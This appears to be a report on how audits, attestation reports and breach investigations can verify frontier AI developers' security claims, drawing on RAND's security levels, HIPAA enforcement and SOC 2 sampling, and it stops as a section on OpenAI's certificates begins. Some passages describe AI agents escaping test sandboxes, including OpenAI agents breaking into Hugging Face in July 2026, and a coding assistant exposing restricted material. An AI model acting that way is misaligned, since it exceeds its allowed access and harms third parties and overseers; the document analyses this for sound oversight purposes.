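# What audits and incident investigations show about the security of frontier AI developers

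## What developers claim about security and how outsiders check it

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They make public statements about how well they guard the things other people would like to steal from them. Customers, insurers and governments can rarely see the systems behind those statements, so they check them mainly through audits and incident investigations. An audit is planned in advance and compares a company's security arrangements with a written standard, while an investigation reconstructs what happened after something has gone wrong.

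The most valuable of these things is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND explained why thieves would want them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that kind cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost, pays only to run the model, and can use it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

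Suppose, then, that a developer makes this claim: organised criminals cannot steal our model weights. Anthropic came close to it in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it described as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers". For the claim to hold, a good deal else has to be true:

- The company knows where every copy of the weights is, including the copy that an engineer made for a test and forgot.
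- Something blocks each route to each copy. RAND counted 38 routes in nine categories, from out-of-date software to bribery.
- The same goes for the cloud providers and suppliers that can reach the weights.
- Each block worked all year, and not only on the day when somebody tested it.
- The blocks are strong enough for criminals with money and patience.
- No criminal has a copy already.

The claim can fail if even one item in it is false. RAND stressed that different kinds of attack are often independent paths to the model weights, so extra spending against hackers does not make up for an unlocked door or a bribed employee. Anthropic wrote that its first implementation of ASL-3 would "almost certainly not be perfect". Under the policy then in force, Anthropic itself judged whether the weights were "highly protected" against non-state thieves.

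### Four kinds of claim

The items on that list need different sorts of evidence, because they come down to four different kinds of claim.

1. A control exists. A security control is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit unauthorised access. C# Corner's *AI Safety Level 3 Protections Activated for Claude Opus 4* gives Anthropic's examples: more than 100 controls, among them a rule that two people must approve certain actions, a list of permitted software, and a limit on how fast data can leave secure systems. An outsider can check such a claim by looking at the settings.
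2. The control worked throughout a period. Auditors call this operating effectiveness. The evidence is mostly in logs, the records that computer systems make of logins, commands and network connections.
3. The control would stop a given attacker. This is a prediction. An outsider can test it by hiring people to attack the system, or argue for it from what such attackers have managed elsewhere.
4. No breach has occurred. To support this, somebody has to have looked in places where a breach would have left a trace.

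The limit on outgoing data shows how much these claims differ. Weights are large files, running to terabytes. If a developer capped the outgoing connection at 10 megabits a second (a figure chosen for illustration), a single terabyte would take more than nine days to leave. An auditor can confirm in an afternoon that the cap exists. It is harder to confirm that the cap worked all year, because an engineer may have lifted it for a weekend to move a large dataset. It is harder still to confirm that the cap would stop criminals. A gang with several months could wait nine days unless someone monitors the traffic and responds, or it could carry the data out on a disk.

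Claims that no breach has occurred deserve particular suspicion, because finding no evidence of a breach means little if the developer's monitoring would probably have missed one. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the chance of a theft during the year was 20 per cent and that monitoring would notice half of all thefts. After a year without an alarm, the chance that a theft took place is still about 11 per cent. If monitoring would notice only one theft in ten, the chance is 18 per cent, barely lower than at the start. Low detection rates are plausible. According to RAND, most intrusions by well-resourced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

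### Getting in and getting out

The attackers discussed so far have been people trying to break in. AI developers also face the risk that their own software will escape, which banks and hospitals have had little reason to think about.

An agent is an AI model set up to carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. Developers test their agents' hacking skills by having them attack targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems. If the sandbox has a gap, the test can turn into a real attack on somebody else, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

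Developers can make the same four kinds of claim about containing AI agents as about protecting model weights. A developer may state that a sandbox has no route to the internet, that it had none during any test this year, that it would hold against a more capable model than the last one, or that no agent has ever got out. But evidence about weight security is poor evidence about containment, and the reverse is also true. For example, a strict rule on which employees may read the weights does nothing to keep a test agent off the internet.

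Thefts and incidents involving AI agents also leave different evidence. A thief tries to leave no trace, and the company may have only its logs. With an agent, the developer can keep a transcript of everything the agent did with its tools, and sometimes of its written reasoning, which is far more than investigators of a theft usually have. But the developer owns the transcript, and the victim may be another company that can see only what happened on its own systems.

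Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warned in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an internal coding assistant with broad access to a developer's code might show restricted material to employees who aren't authorized to see it. This would be a failure of access control even if no outsider had broken in and no material had left the company.

### RAND's five security levels

A claim to withstand attackers means little until it names the attackers. The common vocabulary for this comes from RAND's 2024 report, which sets out five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each matches a class of attacker, which RAND described by people, time and money:

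- SL1 likely stops amateurs: one person with limited expertise, several days and up to $1,000.
- SL2 likely stops most opportunistic professionals: one capable hacker with several weeks and up to $10,000.
- SL3 likely stops criminal syndicates and insiders: ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an employee who already has access.
- SL4 likely stops most standard operations by leading state hackers: about 100 specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources behind them.
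- SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states: about 1,000 people with several years, up to $1 billion and techniques years ahead of public knowledge.

The claim about organised criminals is therefore a claim to SL3, or to most of it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* helps show how much that asserts. It estimated how often each class of attacker would succeed by each route against an ordinary technology company with only basic, SL1-type defences. For a single operation by the criminals and insiders that SL3 is meant to stop, it put the chance of success at over 80 per cent for deceiving staff and 60 to 80 per cent for bribery. Success means real progress towards the weights, not necessarily theft. The figures are rough averages of what experts told RAND, so they are better read as informed opinion than as measurement.

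Each level has a goal, which is to stop a certain attacker, and what RAND called a benchmark, a list of measures that it estimated to be the minimum for reaching that goal. A company that says "we are at SL3" may mean that it has put the listed measures in place, or it may be predicting that an attack by a criminal syndicate would fail. An auditor can check whether the measures are in place, but that doesn't establish whether they would stop the syndicate.

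The 32 experts RAND interviewed also disagreed about how well the lists serve the goals. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and argued over details at SL3. They had little shared understanding of the problem at the two highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. RAND wrote that the levels were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and that reaching SL5 was not possible at the time.

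Others have since tried to make the scale more like a standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for that level alone. At the top of the scale, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* gives a first set of requirements for withstanding the most capable states, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, has proposed a national effort to bring American AI systems to that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have extended the levels to the techniques behind the models, which are harder to guard than weights because an employee can reveal one in conversation. They note that a company could reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its techniques. A claim to meet a level is therefore incomplete unless the developer specifies what it covers.

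Outsiders also have to check which attackers a company's security standard excludes. Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names and both concern non-state attackers, but in May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote so that its standard no longer covered "sophisticated insiders" or insiders whom a state had compromised. RAND's third class of attacker includes insiders, and its example is a senior member of the research team. A reader who took ASL-3 to mean SL3 would probably have thought Anthropic claimed more protection than it did.

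Outsiders are mostly guessing how secure developers are. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were at about the end of SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker said this was a personal estimate and that no company publicly states where it stands.

### Audits and investigations

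A compliance audit is a planned check of whether an organisation meets the requirements of a stated standard or law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit for AI developers, in which outside experts with deep access to non-public information also verify the companies' own safety and security claims. An incident investigation reconstructs what happened in a breach or suspected breach and which controls failed.

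| | Compliance audit | Incident investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What starts it | The calendar, a law or a customer's demand | A breach, or the suspicion of one |
| Who pays | Usually the company under audit | Usually the company involved; the public, if an authority investigates |
| Who sets the scope | The company and the auditor, within the standard's rules | The company, often through its lawyers, or an authority within its legal powers |
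| What records the outsider sees | Policies, settings, interviews and samples of logs | Surviving logs, copies of affected machines, staff accounts and agent transcripts, as far as access goes |
| What becomes public | Often a certificate or a summary | Anything from nothing to a full report |

Brundage and colleagues report that when AI developers let outside assessors see non-public information, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers can strongly influence the timing, the final output and the scope, meaning the systems, dates and questions the work covers. A company that doesn't want its test sandboxes examined can exclude them, and the resulting report may still be accurate about everything it covers. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's fee also has a reason to please it. Investigators whom a company hires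 after a breach work under much the same pressures, although they have a known event to explain.

Audit findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because the company keeps changing the model and the software around it. They sort audits into four levels, with the auditor taking less on trust at each level, and place the best current practice at the first. They do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

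Even a well-run audit of a cooperative company can miss failures because it checks only a sample. Suppose a control fails on one day in twenty, or about 18 days a year, and the auditor checks 25 days at random. There is about a 28 per cent chance that the auditor finds no failures and reports that the control worked, even though an intruder could have exploited its failure on any of those 18 days. Complete, machine-searchable logs would largely solve this problem if the company kept them and gives the auditor access.

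An incident investigation, by contrast, starts from a failure, so it can show quite conclusively that a control did not stop a particular attacker on a particular day. It provides much weaker evidence that other systems are secure or that the damage was limited. It usually doesn't cover systems the incident never touched, and if logs are missing, the investigator may be unable to tell whether the intruder took one file or all of them.

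In principle, audits seem suited to checking claims that controls exist and, with enough records, that they worked. Investigations seem suited to refuting claims that a control would stop an attacker or that no breach has occurred. The division may be less clear in practice, so the next step is to check the record for which of the four kinds of claim each method has been able to verify.

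## Audits and breach investigations of health data in the United States

The United States has a long record of both audits and breach investigations of health data, because a single regulator conducts both under one set of rules. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the rules made under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). These rules bind health plans, clearinghouses and most health care providers, together called covered entities. They also bind business associates, the outside firms, such as billing companies, that handle patient data for covered entities. *OCR Enforcement Activity*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, cites OCR's estimate of 822,600 covered entities and one million business associates.

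### The Security Rule

The HIPAA Security Rule deals with patient data in electronic form. Organisations must protect it with "reasonable and appropriate" safeguards of three types:

- Administrative safeguards are the management of security, through policies, procedures and the supervision of staff.
- Physical safeguards protect buildings and equipment. A lock on the server room is one.
- Technical safeguards sit in the computer systems themselves. They include access controls, which limit who can open a record, and audit controls, which log what users do.

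The administrative safeguards require an organisation to analyse risk by accurately and thoroughly assessing what could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of all the electronic patient data it holds. The organisation has to find out where the data is, list the threats and weaknesses, and rate how likely and how harmful each one would be. The safeguards also require risk management, which means putting in place enough security to reduce those risks to a reasonable level.

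If a clinic's risk analysis overlooks the spreadsheet of patients on a doctor's laptop, its security plan will leave out the laptop too, even if the clinic guards its main database well. The rule also leaves room for judgement about what is reasonable for a small clinic or a large hospital, so an auditor needs the organization's own analysis to judge whether its safeguards fit its risks. But a written analysis is only evidence that somebody thought about the risks, not that any control worked.

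### How OCR audits

Under the HITECH Act of 2009, HHS must audit covered entities and business associates periodically. OCR ran a pilot in 2011 and 2012, with comprehensive on-site audits of 115 covered entities, and found that they struggled with risk analysis and risk management. In 2016 and 2017 it audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, this time entirely from documents. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) describes the procedure:

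1. Selection. OCR sorted covered entities into categories, such as hospitals, pharmacies and health plans, and drew from each at random. It checked whether those it drew had a conflict of interest with its contractor or were already under OCR investigation. The 166 covered entities then listed their business associates, and OCR drew 41 from the combined list.
2. Document request. Each organisation had 10 business days to upload what OCR asked for. On risk analysis, OCR wanted current and earlier analyses, the procedures behind them and evidence that staff followed the procedures.
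3. Desk review. OCR compared the documents with its audit protocol, which divides the HIPAA rules into 180 requirements. It assigned 63 of the covered entities at random to a review of risk analysis and risk management. The other 103 had a review of privacy and breach notification instead. All 41 business associates had to show their risk analysis, their risk management and their notices of any breaches.
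4. Rating. OCR scored each requirement from 1 to 5. A 1 meant compliance and a 2 meant substantial compliance. A 3 meant an inadequate attempt, a 4 meant negligible effort (such as policies copied from a trade association's template), and a 5 meant no evidence of a serious attempt.
5. Report. The organisation could comment on draft findings or describe its corrections before OCR wrote the final report. OCR published the combined results in December 2020.

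These are the numbers of organisations that received each rating on the two security requirements:

| Rating | Risk analysis: covered entities | Risk analysis: business associates | Risk management: covered entities | Risk management: business associates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 15 | 8 |
| 4 | 21 | 12 | 28 | 21 |
| 5 | 13 | 6 | 16 | 7 |
| Total | 63 | 41 | 63 | 41 |

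Only 14 per cent of the 63 covered entities earned a 1 or a 2 for risk analysis, and 6 per cent did for risk management. The sample is small, but if we treat it as a simple random one, the true share with an adequate risk analysis was probably between 8 and 25 per cent. Covered entities did much better on deadlines. Of the 103 that OCR checked on breach notification, 71 per cent had told patients about small breaches on time.

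It is less clear how well the low security ratings measure security. Some organisations sent OCR irrelevant papers, including a description of a patient's prescription coverage and a code-of-conduct form for employees. Of the 56 organisations that responded to their draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misunderstood the law or the document request. OCR did ask for evidence that organisations had carried out their plans, and it found some that had promised to encrypt data and never did. But it relied on documents that the organisations chose to send, so a hospital with decent security could have received a 5 because its paperwork was disorganised, and one with excellent paperwork could have received a 1 while its servers ran software with known vulnerabilities.

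OCR was less able to check claims that no breach had occurred. Thirty-two of the 41 business associates said they had not had one, and OCR marked the notification requirement as not applicable to them. OCR also suggested that many business associates should get better at recognising which security incidents are breaches, so some of the 32 may have had a breach without knowing it.

### The Inspector General's review

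HHS's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, examined how OCR ran its audit programme from 2016 to 2020 in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024). Its staff interviewed OCR officials, studied OCR's procedures and contracts, and read 30 of the 207 final audit reports. All 30 concerned hospitals or health systems. They were probably all the reports on such organisations, since OCR had audited 25 hospitals and five health systems. The sample left out small practices and business associates, which together made up more than half of the 207.

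The Inspector General found that OCR had met its legal duty to audit, but that its audits were too narrow to assess how well organisations protected electronic patient data. OCR had checked only 8 of its 180 requirements. Two of the eight were administrative safeguards under the Security Rule, and none were physical or technical safeguards.

OCR did not audit any organisation on all eight requirements. It audited each covered entity on either five requirements for privacy and breach notification or two for security. As a result, about half of the 207 organisations went through a HIPAA audit in which OCR did not examine their Security Rule safeguards. These organisations could still truthfully tell customers that the regulator had audited them under HIPAA.

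OCR also did little with its findings. It identified serious compliance problems at more than 70 organisations but opened a compliance review, its term for a follow-up investigation, at three of them, and only one of those reviews concerned the Security Rule. OCR did not require the audited organisations to correct any problems or confirm that they had.

The Inspector General also concluded that OCR's oversight was not effective at improving cybersecurity. This is plausible, but the Inspector General based it on the lack of follow-up, without testing hospitals' defences or comparing breaches at audited and unaudited hospitals. Researchers have come closer to such a comparison with hospitals that attested to their own security.

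The review ended with four recommendations. The HHS Office of Inspector General's web page for *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* lists all four as closed in July 2026, one of them without OCR having carried it out:

| Recommendation | OCR's reply in 2024 | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Extend audits to physical and technical safeguards | Agreed, given enough money | Closed, implemented |
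| Set standards to ensure that organisations correct deficiencies promptly | Disagreed | Closed, not implemented |
| Set criteria for when an audit finding leads to a compliance review | Agreed | Closed, implemented |
| Define measures of whether audits improve protection | Agreed | Closed, implemented |

OCR objected to the recommendation on deficiencies partly because of limits on its powers. It argued that under the HITECH Act an organisation can pay a civil money penalty instead of agreeing to a corrective plan, and that OCR cannot seek a court order to make it fix the problem. OCR had asked Congress for that power. It had also designed the audits as voluntary technical help, and it expected fewer organisations to take part if an audit could end in a penalty. The Inspector General replied that an organisation that pays a penalty must still follow the rules. Both can be right, since the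 organisation would still have a duty to fix the problem even though OCR has no quick way to make it do so.

The other obstacle to enforcing corrections was money. OCR told the Inspector General that between fiscal years 2010 and 2023 the complaints it received each year rose from 11,426 to 46,401, and reports of large breaches rose from 2 to 721. Over the same period its investigative staff fell from 130 to 91. OCR said enforcing corrections at every audited organisation would take staff away from investigating breaches and complaints.

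### Audits since 2017

OCR carried out no audits for several years after 2017, and official accounts conflict about when it resumed. HHS announced on its audit programme page that OCR had begun its 2024-2025 audits, which would cover 50 organisations and the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. The trade publication HIPAA Journal reported that Tim Noonan, a deputy director at OCR, said the audits began in December 2024. But in its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule Compliance* for 2024, OCR said it had started no audits that year because it lacked the money. Perhaps it announced the audits in December and contacted the first organisations in 2025.

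In early September 2026, HHS was still promising on its website to report the findings once the audits were complete. The Inspector General closed the recommendation on physical and technical safeguards as implemented, which suggests that OCR has widened its audits, but the public cannot yet see ratings for those safeguards. The website also still listed the planned changes to the Security Rule as a notice of proposed rulemaking, so they had apparently not taken effect.

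### How OCR investigates a breach

Most breach investigations begin when an organisation reports its own breach. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024 sets out the rules. If a breach affects 500 or more people, the covered entity must notify them and HHS without unreasonable delay, and no later than 60 days after discovering the breach. It can report smaller breaches once a year. Breaches of properly encrypted data are exempt.

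Under the definition of a breach, an organisation must assume that one occurred after most kinds of unauthorised access to patient data, unless it can demonstrate a low probability that anyone compromised the data. One factor it must consider is whether someone actually acquired or viewed the data. A hospital that kept no logs will find that hard to rule out, so having no evidence of theft does little to help its case.

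OCR opens an investigation into every reported breach that affects 500 or more people. Organisations reported 663 such breaches in 2024, affecting about 243 million people, 192 million of them in a single breach. They also reported 74,299 smaller breaches, and OCR investigated two of those.

Investigators can interview staff, take witness statements, demand data and visit the site. The law requires organisations to cooperate, and OCR can issue subpoenas if they don't, although it issued none in 2024. If the investigators find violations, OCR usually asks for corrective action first. In more serious cases it negotiates a resolution agreement, in which the organisation typically pays a settlement and accepts a corrective action plan that OCR monitors for one to three years. If the talks fail, OCR can propose a civil money penalty, which the organisation can contest at a hearing.

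### A settlement compared with a desk audit

Investigations can take years. In *OCR continues busy start to 2025 with three more HIPAA settlements*, the lawyers LaMaster and Montague (2025) describe a $3 million settlement with Solara Medical Supplies, a distributor of glucose monitors and insulin pumps. OCR began investigating in November 2019, after Solara reported that an intruder had got in through phishing, and announced the settlement in January 2025.

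According to HHS's *OCR Settles Four Ransomware Investigations*, published in April 2026, the medical screening company Assured Imaging reported in May 2020 that ransomware had infected one of its servers. The breach affected 244,813 people, and the data included diagnoses, laboratory results and medications. Assured Imaging paid $375,000 and accepted a corrective action plan with two years of monitoring.

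OCR determined that the company had failed in three ways. Imagine that OCR had chosen it for a desk audit of the 2016 kind shortly before the attack:

- Assured Imaging had no accurate and thorough risk analysis. A desk audit could have found this, provided that OCR had assigned the company to the security group.
- It had disclosed patient data impermissibly. A desk audit would have missed any exposure already under way, because OCR did not check the physical and technical safeguards that keep intruders out.
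- It notified patients of the breach too late. This failure lay in the future. Even for past breaches, OCR tested the timing of notices only in the privacy group, and only with breaches that affected fewer than 500 people.

Despite its narrow scope, the desk audit could have caught the missing risk analysis before the attack. HHS announced settlements with four organisations that day and did not name a failed technical safeguard at any of them. A reader cannot tell from the published outcome of the investigation how the intruder reached Assured Imaging's server, or which control would have stopped the attack.

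The case of Consociate, a benefits administrator that settled on the same day, better illustrates what an investigation adds. Consociate reported in late 2021 that ransomware had encrypted some of its systems. It learned only afterwards that an attacker had gained access through phishing in July 2020 and then reached a server holding patient data. If OCR had audited the company in early 2021 and asked for its breach notices, Consociate would have had none for this intrusion and could have said in good faith that it knew of no breach.

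Settlements also give OCR leverage that it lacks after an audit. *2025 Enforcement Trends*, an article on Mondaq, reports that many of the corrective action plans of 2025 involved several years of close monitoring. Organisations had to complete a full risk analysis, act on it, train their staff and keep their security policies up to date. These requirements largely address the weaknesses that OCR found in its 2016 and 2017 audits and left the organisations to correct on their own.

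### What the risk-analysis cases can and cannot prove

OCR has made risk analysis a priority. With the four settlements of April 2026, it counted 19 completed ransomware investigations and 13 completed cases in its Risk Analysis Initiative. These counts depend on how OCR labels its cases. The law firm McDonald Hopkins had reported the 12th initiative case earlier in the year, in *OCR announces 11th and 12th Risk Analysis Initiative enforcement actions*, so OCR seems to have added only one of the four April cases to the initiative, though it found a defective risk analysis in all four. The compliance vendor Medcurity, in *HIPAA Enforcement & Breach Trends Through Mid-2026*, reports that OCR cited a risk analysis failure in every recent settlement over a Security Rule violation.

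The audits give reason to be cautious about blaming breaches on neglected risk analysis. In 2016 and 2017, 86 per cent of covered entities and 83 per cent of business associates received a 3 or worse for risk analysis, whether or not they had suffered a breach. The April settlements involved three covered entities and one business associate. At the audit rates, four such organisations picked at random would all receive a 3 or worse about 52 per cent of the time.

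So the four cases show little difference between organisations that suffer breaches and everyone else. The comparison is rough, because the audit ratings are years older than the cases and OCR may apply a different test in investigations than in audits. Testing whether risk analysis prevents breaches would require breach rates for organisations with good and bad analyses, and neither the audit ratings nor a list of settlements provides them.

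### How each method selects its cases

The audits came closer to a fair sample of the industry, but they were not free of bias. OCR chose organisations at random within categories, then checked whether any were already under investigation. If it dropped those, as seems likely, it removed some of the organisations with recent large breaches. Participation was also voluntary, and organisations that knew their records were poor had a reason to decline. Both effects would make the industry look better than it was, which makes the bad ratings more striking. The bigger limitation was that OCR audited only 207 organisations, about one in 8,800 of the estimated 1.8 million covered entities and business associates.

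Investigations, by contrast, over-represent organisations where something has gone wrong, and they miss failures that nobody noticed. A hospital that detects an intruder must report the breach and face an investigation, but one with poor monitoring may never learn that it has anything to report. The threshold of 500 people also skews investigations towards large organisations, because a small clinic may not have that many patients.

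In 2024 OCR closed 785 breach investigations and resolved 12 of them, about 1.5 per cent, with settlements or penalties. It also completed 1,370 investigations that began with a complaint, and found insufficient evidence of a violation in 704. The announced settlements cover the worst cases, or at least those OCR thought worth pursuing, so they can't be used to estimate how common any failure is.

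### What carries over to AI developers

The duty to analyse risk would transfer easily to AI developers. A developer would list every copy of its model weights and every route by which a test agent could reach the internet, just as health organisations must find every place that holds patient data. An auditor could ask for the list and look for copies and routes missing from it. The presumption of a breach would also be useful. A developer that had lost its logs after an intrusion would have to treat the weights as compromised unless it could show otherwise, which would give it a strong reason to keep the logs.

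Random sampling matters much less for frontier AI developers, because there are few enough that an auditor could examine all of them. The time would be better spent testing technical safeguards at each company than collecting a few documents from hundreds. Settling in advance what happens when a developer fails an audit would also be important, since OCR's audits uncovered serious problems that the agency had no procedure for pursuing.

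AI developers would need a different reporting trigger. A threshold of 500 people makes sense when the harm falls on identifiable patients, but the theft of a model's weights may expose nobody's personal data. A more suitable trigger would be any unauthorised access to the weights, or any agent that gets out of its sandbox. Developers can still report only what they detect. Self-reporting would probably catch a smaller share of weight thefts than of ransomware attacks on hospitals, because a ransomware gang has to reveal itself to collect a ransom, while someone who has copied a model's weights has good reason to stay hidden.

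OCR's pace would also be a problem in investigating a frontier AI developer. Nearly six years passed between Assured Imaging's breach report and its settlement, and a frontier developer would replace its models and much of its infrastructure several times in that period. To help anyone decide whether to trust the developer's current systems, an investigation would have to produce findings within weeks, which requires quick access to logs and staff. The organizations OCR investigates have a legal duty to cooperate, but an outsider investigating an AI developer may have only the developer's consent.

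## Security certificates and attestation reports

In its health data audits, OCR decided whom to audit and which requirements to check, but a software company that wants to reassure its customers buys its own audit and decides much of what the auditor will examine. Most such companies buy a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, or both. A SOC 2 report is an attestation report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's description of its own controls. In an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a certification body states that a company manages information security as that international standard requires. AI developers show both to business customers.

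### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced SOC 2 in 2011 for cloud and technology companies, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. Only a firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) may sign a report. The company hires the firm and pays it, and the work then goes roughly like this:

1. The company chooses the system. An AI developer might pick its API, the service through which other firms' software uses its models, and leave out its research computers.
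2. The company chooses the categories. AICPA has five: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Security is compulsory, as Bright Defense's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* explains, and the company picks from the others to suit its services.
3. Management describes the system and its controls, and signs a statement that the description is fair. The audit firm Linford & Co writes that the auditor often drafts the description and the company reviews it. In that case the auditor ends up giving an opinion on text it wrote.
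4. The company matches its controls to AICPA's criteria. The criteria come with "points of focus", which are suggestions about what a control might address. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* notes that a company's controls need not address every one of them. The company and the auditor judge whether the controls meet the criteria overall.
5. The auditor tests the controls and reports the tests, the results and an opinion.

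The criteria leave many details to each company. For example, they call for a company to remove access that people no longer need, but they don't set a deadline. One company may promise to close a departing worker's account within a day and another within two weeks, and both can get a clean report if the auditor accepts their controls as suitable.

The opinion also depends on what the company has promised customers, because the auditor considers whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company meets those commitments. A developer that promises to keep customers' prompts confidential can expect the auditor to test the controls that protect them. If it has promised customers nothing about its model weights, the auditor may have no reason to test who can copy them.

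SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. This makes a Type 2 report much better evidence that a control worked over time. Even so, the auditor does not predict that the controls would stop a criminal syndicate or conclude that nobody has broken in.

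When a test fails, the auditor records an exception. For example, an auditor might check 25 employees who left and find that one could still log in nine days after leaving. If other controls made up for the delay, the auditor can list the exception and still give an unqualified (clean) opinion. If the failure meant that the company did not meet one of the criteria, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the controls except in that respect. An adverse opinion rejects the company's claims as a whole. The auditor can also disclaim an opinion if it could not get enough evidence.

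To know what the auditor found, a customer has to read the opinion and the list of exceptions in a SOC 2 report. TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* describes the result as a pass or a fail, and many customers treat it that way, but this leaves out most of the findings. A company that received a qualified opinion can still truthfully say it has a SOC 2 report.

### How ISO/IEC 27001 certification works

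ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to find and address its security risks. Like the HIPAA Security Rule, it starts from the organisation's own risk analysis.

The organisation first sets the scope of the system. It assesses the risks within that scope, chooses controls to reduce them, and compares its choice with a reference list of 93 controls in the standard's annex. It then produces a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, the reasons for them and whether they are in place, and justifies leaving out any control in the annex. A company without its own data centre might leave out some controls on physical equipment. The auditor can challenge a weak justification, but the organisation decides which controls to include.

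The organisation then pays a certification body to audit the system in two stages. The auditor first reviews the documents, then checks whether the organisation does what they require. If the auditor finds a major nonconformity, such as a missing required process, the organisation has to correct it before it can get a certificate. For a minor nonconformity, a plan to correct it is usually enough. A national accreditation body oversees the certification body.

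The certificate lasts three years. During that time, the certification body makes surveillance visits, usually once a year, and each visit covers only part of the system. An organisation can let a control lapse after one visit and restore it before the next without affecting its certificate, unless the auditor looks through the records for those months.

A security certificate is a short document that gives the organisation's name, the scope and the dates, and organisations often publish it. A SOC 2 report may run to a hundred pages and contain the auditor's tests, but the company normally shows it only to customers.

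### FedRAMP and ISO/IEC 42001

Cloud services sold to United States federal agencies have to meet a fixed set of controls under the government's authorisation programme, FedRAMP. The set depends on the service's impact level (low, moderate or high). An independent assessor tests the service before it is authorised, and afterwards the company has to keep reporting on vulnerabilities and have the service reassessed regularly. This removes one weakness of SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, because a company can't leave out a control it finds awkward. But the authorisation covers only a defined service, which may be a separate version built for government.

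ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, though its name could be mistaken for that of a security standard. It requires an organisation to set policies for its AI systems, assess how they might affect people, and assign responsibility for them from design to retirement. A developer could do all of that well and still leave its model weights on a poorly guarded server, so the certificate is evidence of organised management but very little evidence of protection against theft.

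The AICPA is also developing an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The certification is in a pilot phase, and the partners expect to launch it fully in early 2027.

### What a clean sample proves

Auditors seldom check everything. For a control that operates many times a day, they commonly test somewhere between 25 and 60 cases.

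A control that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 28 per cent chance of passing a random check of 25 cases (0.95 to the power 25). A developer that changes its employees' access rights 20,000 times a year could therefore pass the check even though nobody approved 1,000 of those changes.

A customer who reads the report has the reverse problem. The sample was clean, and the customer wants to know how bad the true failure rate could be. The usual approach is to find the rate *p* at which a clean sample of *n* cases would turn up only 5 per cent of the time:

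(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is then below *p*. These are the results for different samples:

| Cases checked, all in order | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A sample of 25 with no violations is thus compatible with 2,000 violations a year at this developer. Lowering the upper bound on the violation rate to 1 per cent takes about twelve times as much work, which few companies would want to pay for.

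Testing a small sample works reasonably well for routine errors. If managers don't understand the approval rule, they will break it often, and even a small sample will probably include some violations. The harm from these errors is also roughly proportional to how often they happen, so a company that cuts late account removals from 10 per cent to 2 per cent has removed most of the problem.

An attacker may need only a single gap, which an audit based on sampling can miss. Suppose a developer has 2,000 servers and has misconfigured one so that anyone on the company network can read its files. A random sample of 25 servers has a 1.25 per cent chance of including that server. To have a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would need to check 1,900 servers. An intruder on the network can scan every server they can reach, looking for one with readable files.

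Many companies now use software that can check the settings of all 2,000 servers every hour, which largely solves the sampling problem for settings. But the software checks only the servers on its list. The engineer's forgotten copy of the model weights is likely to be on a machine missing from that list, and an auditor who samples from the same list will miss it too.

### Reading OpenAI's certificates

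OpenAI publishes enough about its audits to show how a customer can use these documents, and where the public has to stop.

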